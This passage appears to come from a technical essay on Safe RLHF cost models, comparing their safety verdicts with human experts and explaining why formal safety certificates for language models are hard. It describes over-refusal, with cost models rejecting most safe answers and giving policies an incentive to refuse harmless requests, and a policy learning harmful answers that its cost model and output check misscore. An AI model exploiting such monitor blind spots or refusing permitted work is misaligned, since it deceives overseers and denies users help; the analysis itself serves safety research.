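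Such proofs need an assumption about what human judgements measure. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), for example, assumes that every answer has a true cost and that people's comparisons depend on these costs according to the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators consistently overlook some kind of harm, more data won't reveal it.

### How far cost models differ from human judgement

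On their own test data, Dai and colleagues found that the cost model correctly identified the more harmful of two answers in about 75% of pairs. It classified answers as safe or unsafe with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The human labels matter because a model with an error rate of about 15% can't be used to confirm that 2.45% of answers are harmful.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, compared cost models with human experts on a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 answers as safe, and the experts judged 8 of those unsafe. A policy could therefore satisfy this cost model on every answer and still give unsafe answers about 9% of the time (95% interval about 4% to 16%). Training could increase this share because it favours answers with low cost scores, including harmful ones that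 the cost model scores too low.

Most of the errors were rejections of safe answers. The experts found at least 714 of the 1,000 answers safe, so the cost model wrongly rejected at least 628. It often seemed to react to words instead of meaning, as when it rejected an answer that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith. On XSTest, which mixes harmless prompts that contain alarming words with harmful ones, its verdicts scored 0.07, compared with 0.89 for human verdicts. A policy trained on such a cost model has a strong incentive to refuse harmless requests.

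These figures need some caution. Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival cost model, and they labelled any information that could be used maliciously as unsafe. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a Safe RLHF cost model passed 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers, not 9%. The prompts differed, but such a large gap suggests that the cost models or their thresholds did too.

Sensitivity to keywords is a more convincing explanation for the false alarms than the comparisons between answers, which Pandit and colleagues also blame. They argue that five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could push a safe answer's cost above zero just because another answer is safer. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels with each comparison, so the comparisons do not outnumber the labels.

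The rival cost model learns from safety labels alone. It passed 786 of the same 1,000 answers, and the experts judged 72 of those 786 unsafe. It therefore rejected far fewer safe answers, but about 9% of the answers it passed were still unsafe.

### Why a Lyapunov certificate is out of reach

Within a single answer, the dynamics are known exactly because each action adds a token to the text. A Lyapunov function could in principle give the expected final cost from any partial answer, plus a constant to keep it non-negative. Checking this function would be difficult because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Verifiers for robot controllers cover infinitely many states by bounding how much a function can change within a small region. Text has no obvious equivalent, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

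In a conversation, the next state also depends on what the user writes and, for an agent, on what its tools return. No equations of motion describe users or tools, so a certificate for a whole conversation would need a reliable model of both. Safe RLHF avoided this problem by training only on single exchanges.

Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model answers. A check on the finished answer works like a robot's safety filter, but it uses a learned model of harm instead of a model of the robot's brakes. If the same cost model trains the policy and checks its answers, the check will miss harmful answers that the policy has learned to give because the cost model scores them as safe.
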